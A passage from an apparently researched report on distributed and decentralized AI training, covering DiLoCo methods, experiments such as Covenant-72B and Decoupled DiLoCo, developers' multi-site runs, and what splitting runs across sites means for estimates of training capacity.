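4. They apply the average change to the starting model, along with some of the change from earlier rounds (called momentum), and begin again from the result.

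With M sites, the average change to each parameter is

Average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (value after local training − starting value)

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. For the trillion-parameter model, 500 steps of five seconds would take about 42 minutes. Sending the changes over a 10-gigabit connection would take 27 minutes at 16 bits, or just under 7 minutes at 4 bits.

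Newer versions of DiLoCo also send data while the chips keep computing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes exchanging one part of the model at a time, using 4-bit numbers. It reports about the same quality as ordinary training with 1/400 of the bandwidth.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. The loss seems to grow with the number of groups that train separately. From published test results, Epoch AI calculates that a developer using eight groups instead of one would need 1.5 times as much training compute to compensate. A simple extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.14 for two groups and 6 for 10,000.

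The study behind that calculation, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), had more positive results. It found that DiLoCo often produced a better model than ordinary training from the same amount of text, with less than a hundredth of the communication. The two findings can both be true if DiLoCo does better than ordinary training with a few groups but loses this advantage as groups are added.

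### How well do these methods work?

The largest recent experiments differ in what they can show about quality:

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Separate groups | Comparison with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | none under equal conditions |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | none under equal conditions |
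| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 | 69.8% against 70.1% on text tests |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 | about equal |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | not given | 8, across the US | speed only |

The best evidence on quality comes from Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two approaches on the same models and data. In its version, a central program collects changes from whichever groups are ready, so a broken or slow group doesn't stop the rest. With eight groups, the 5-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 points lower on text tests and 0.1 points higher on image tests than the same model trained the ordinary way.

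With 16 groups and a smaller model, the text score was 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training, and the image score 4.6 points lower. That fits the view that more groups reduce quality. A company linking a few large campuses would need only a handful of groups.

Similar scores after pre-training don't guarantee equally good finished models. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most studies had not tested models after fine-tuning. According to Douillard and colleagues, the DiLoCo variant in that study did worse than ordinary training even before fine-tuning. After post-training, their own DiLoCo model with 5 billion parameters scored 18.6 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, against 21.4 percent for ordinary training, but 35.4 percent against 23.8 percent on school mathematics. A third model, trained with DiLoCo under simulated hardware failures, scored 28.7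 percent on the mathematics test, so differences of several points may be mostly chance.

The same researchers trained the model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives the speed of the links as 2 to 5 gigabits per second and describes the method as more than 20 times faster than ordinary training. The paper puts the advantage at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved enough bandwidth for ordinary training. The experiment shows that DiLoCo works over slow links, but not that it is faster than ordinary training over fast ones.

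*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test under harder conditions. A model was trained over the internet by up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Participants could join or leave at will. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time.

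The exchange was that short because each participant sent only the largest 1.6 percent of the changes, at 2 bits each. Even so, the paper's connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads look too low for the reported time. With 20 participants, each would download about 300 gigabits per round, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The reported time fits if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would make the download speed 4 gigabits per second.

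Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled because the models used different data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it doesn't show how the method would compare with a current data center run.

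All of these runs used far less computation than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The controlled 5-billion-parameter comparison used about 3 × 10²² operations per run, less than a ten-thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet could technically work at frontier scale, but doubts that independent developers will gather enough chips this decade.

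Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Most of the chips only generate attempts at tasks, and they can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 nodes to train a model with 32 billion parameters this way. As developers spend more of their training compute on reinforcement learning, they could move a growing share of it away from the main site.

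### What developers have reported

Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models across several data centers, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are unclear. "Several data centers" could mean neighboring buildings, which would count as one machine under the campus definition. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* says more specifically that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together.

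The usual example from OpenAI is GPT-4.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, describes it as a model that one company trained across many sites, citing OpenAI as the source. The number of sites and the links between them are again not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used ordinary training or a method like DiLoCo.

In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. At 16 bits per parameter, the corrections for a model of this size come to about 5.4 terabits per step, which one fiber pair can carry in about a tenth of a second.

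Microsoft has gone furthest in building a network to spread training runs over several sites. According to its *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of single facilities, and the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year to connect its sites. Microsoft built some of this network and repurposed older cables for the rest. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described it as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

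Microsoft announced the connection between its two Fairwater sites in November 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, the first building at the Wisconsin site began operating in April 2026, so the two sites could not have shared a training run at the time of the announcement. Microsoft has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both sites.

The spending suggests that Microsoft is serious about the plan. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has said that Microsoft signed fiber deals worth more than \$10 billion. That is far more than Epoch AI's estimate for the 10-gigawatt network, but Microsoft's network is much longer and connects many more places.

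### Do companies need to split their runs yet?

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them. Long links between sites can fail, and building in several states means dealing with more permits. Future training methods might also need more communication than long links can carry. However, a company with several smaller sites can use spare power wherever it exists, and can add another site when it needs more.

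In November 2025, Epoch AI concluded that single sites were growing fast enough that training runs would not need to be split across sites for at least two years. It expected the largest training run in late 2027 to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and a single Fairwater site to have twice that many.

That margin has since shrunk. QTS's Cedar Rapids campus, the largest site now projected for November 2027, would have only 1.4 times what the run needs, and it is already behind schedule. If it were several months late, the largest finished site would probably be too small, and the run would have to use a second site or take longer.

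If training runs keep getting longer, the largest would need only about half as many chips, so Epoch AI's conclusion could still hold. But that run would still take up most of Colossus 2, and developers rarely use so much of a site for one run.

### How this affects estimates of training capacity

If a developer splits a training run across sites, it can use more computing power than the largest single machine has. OpenAI, for example, uses Stargate Abilene and probably shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft. Together these sites had about 1.79 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026, 21 percent more than Colossus 2. If OpenAI had both sites to itself, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

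Adding up a company's sites can overstate the computing capacity it could use for one training run. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, NVIDIA's at Colossus 1 and Google's at Lake Mariner. These three sites have about 1.39 million H100-equivalents, but a run using all of them would have to work across three kinds of chips with different software. Douillard and colleagues combined two types of Google TPU without a clear loss of quality, which is much easier.

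Spreading a run over several sites also affects growth rates. If the largest run used one site today and four equally large sites in two years, the annual growth factor of its hardware would be twice that of the largest site.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing a shift to training across several sites, because satellite images don't show which sites exchange training data. Grid operators might detect ordinary multi-site training, since the sites' power use should rise and fall together. That sign could disappear with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets each site work at its own pace.
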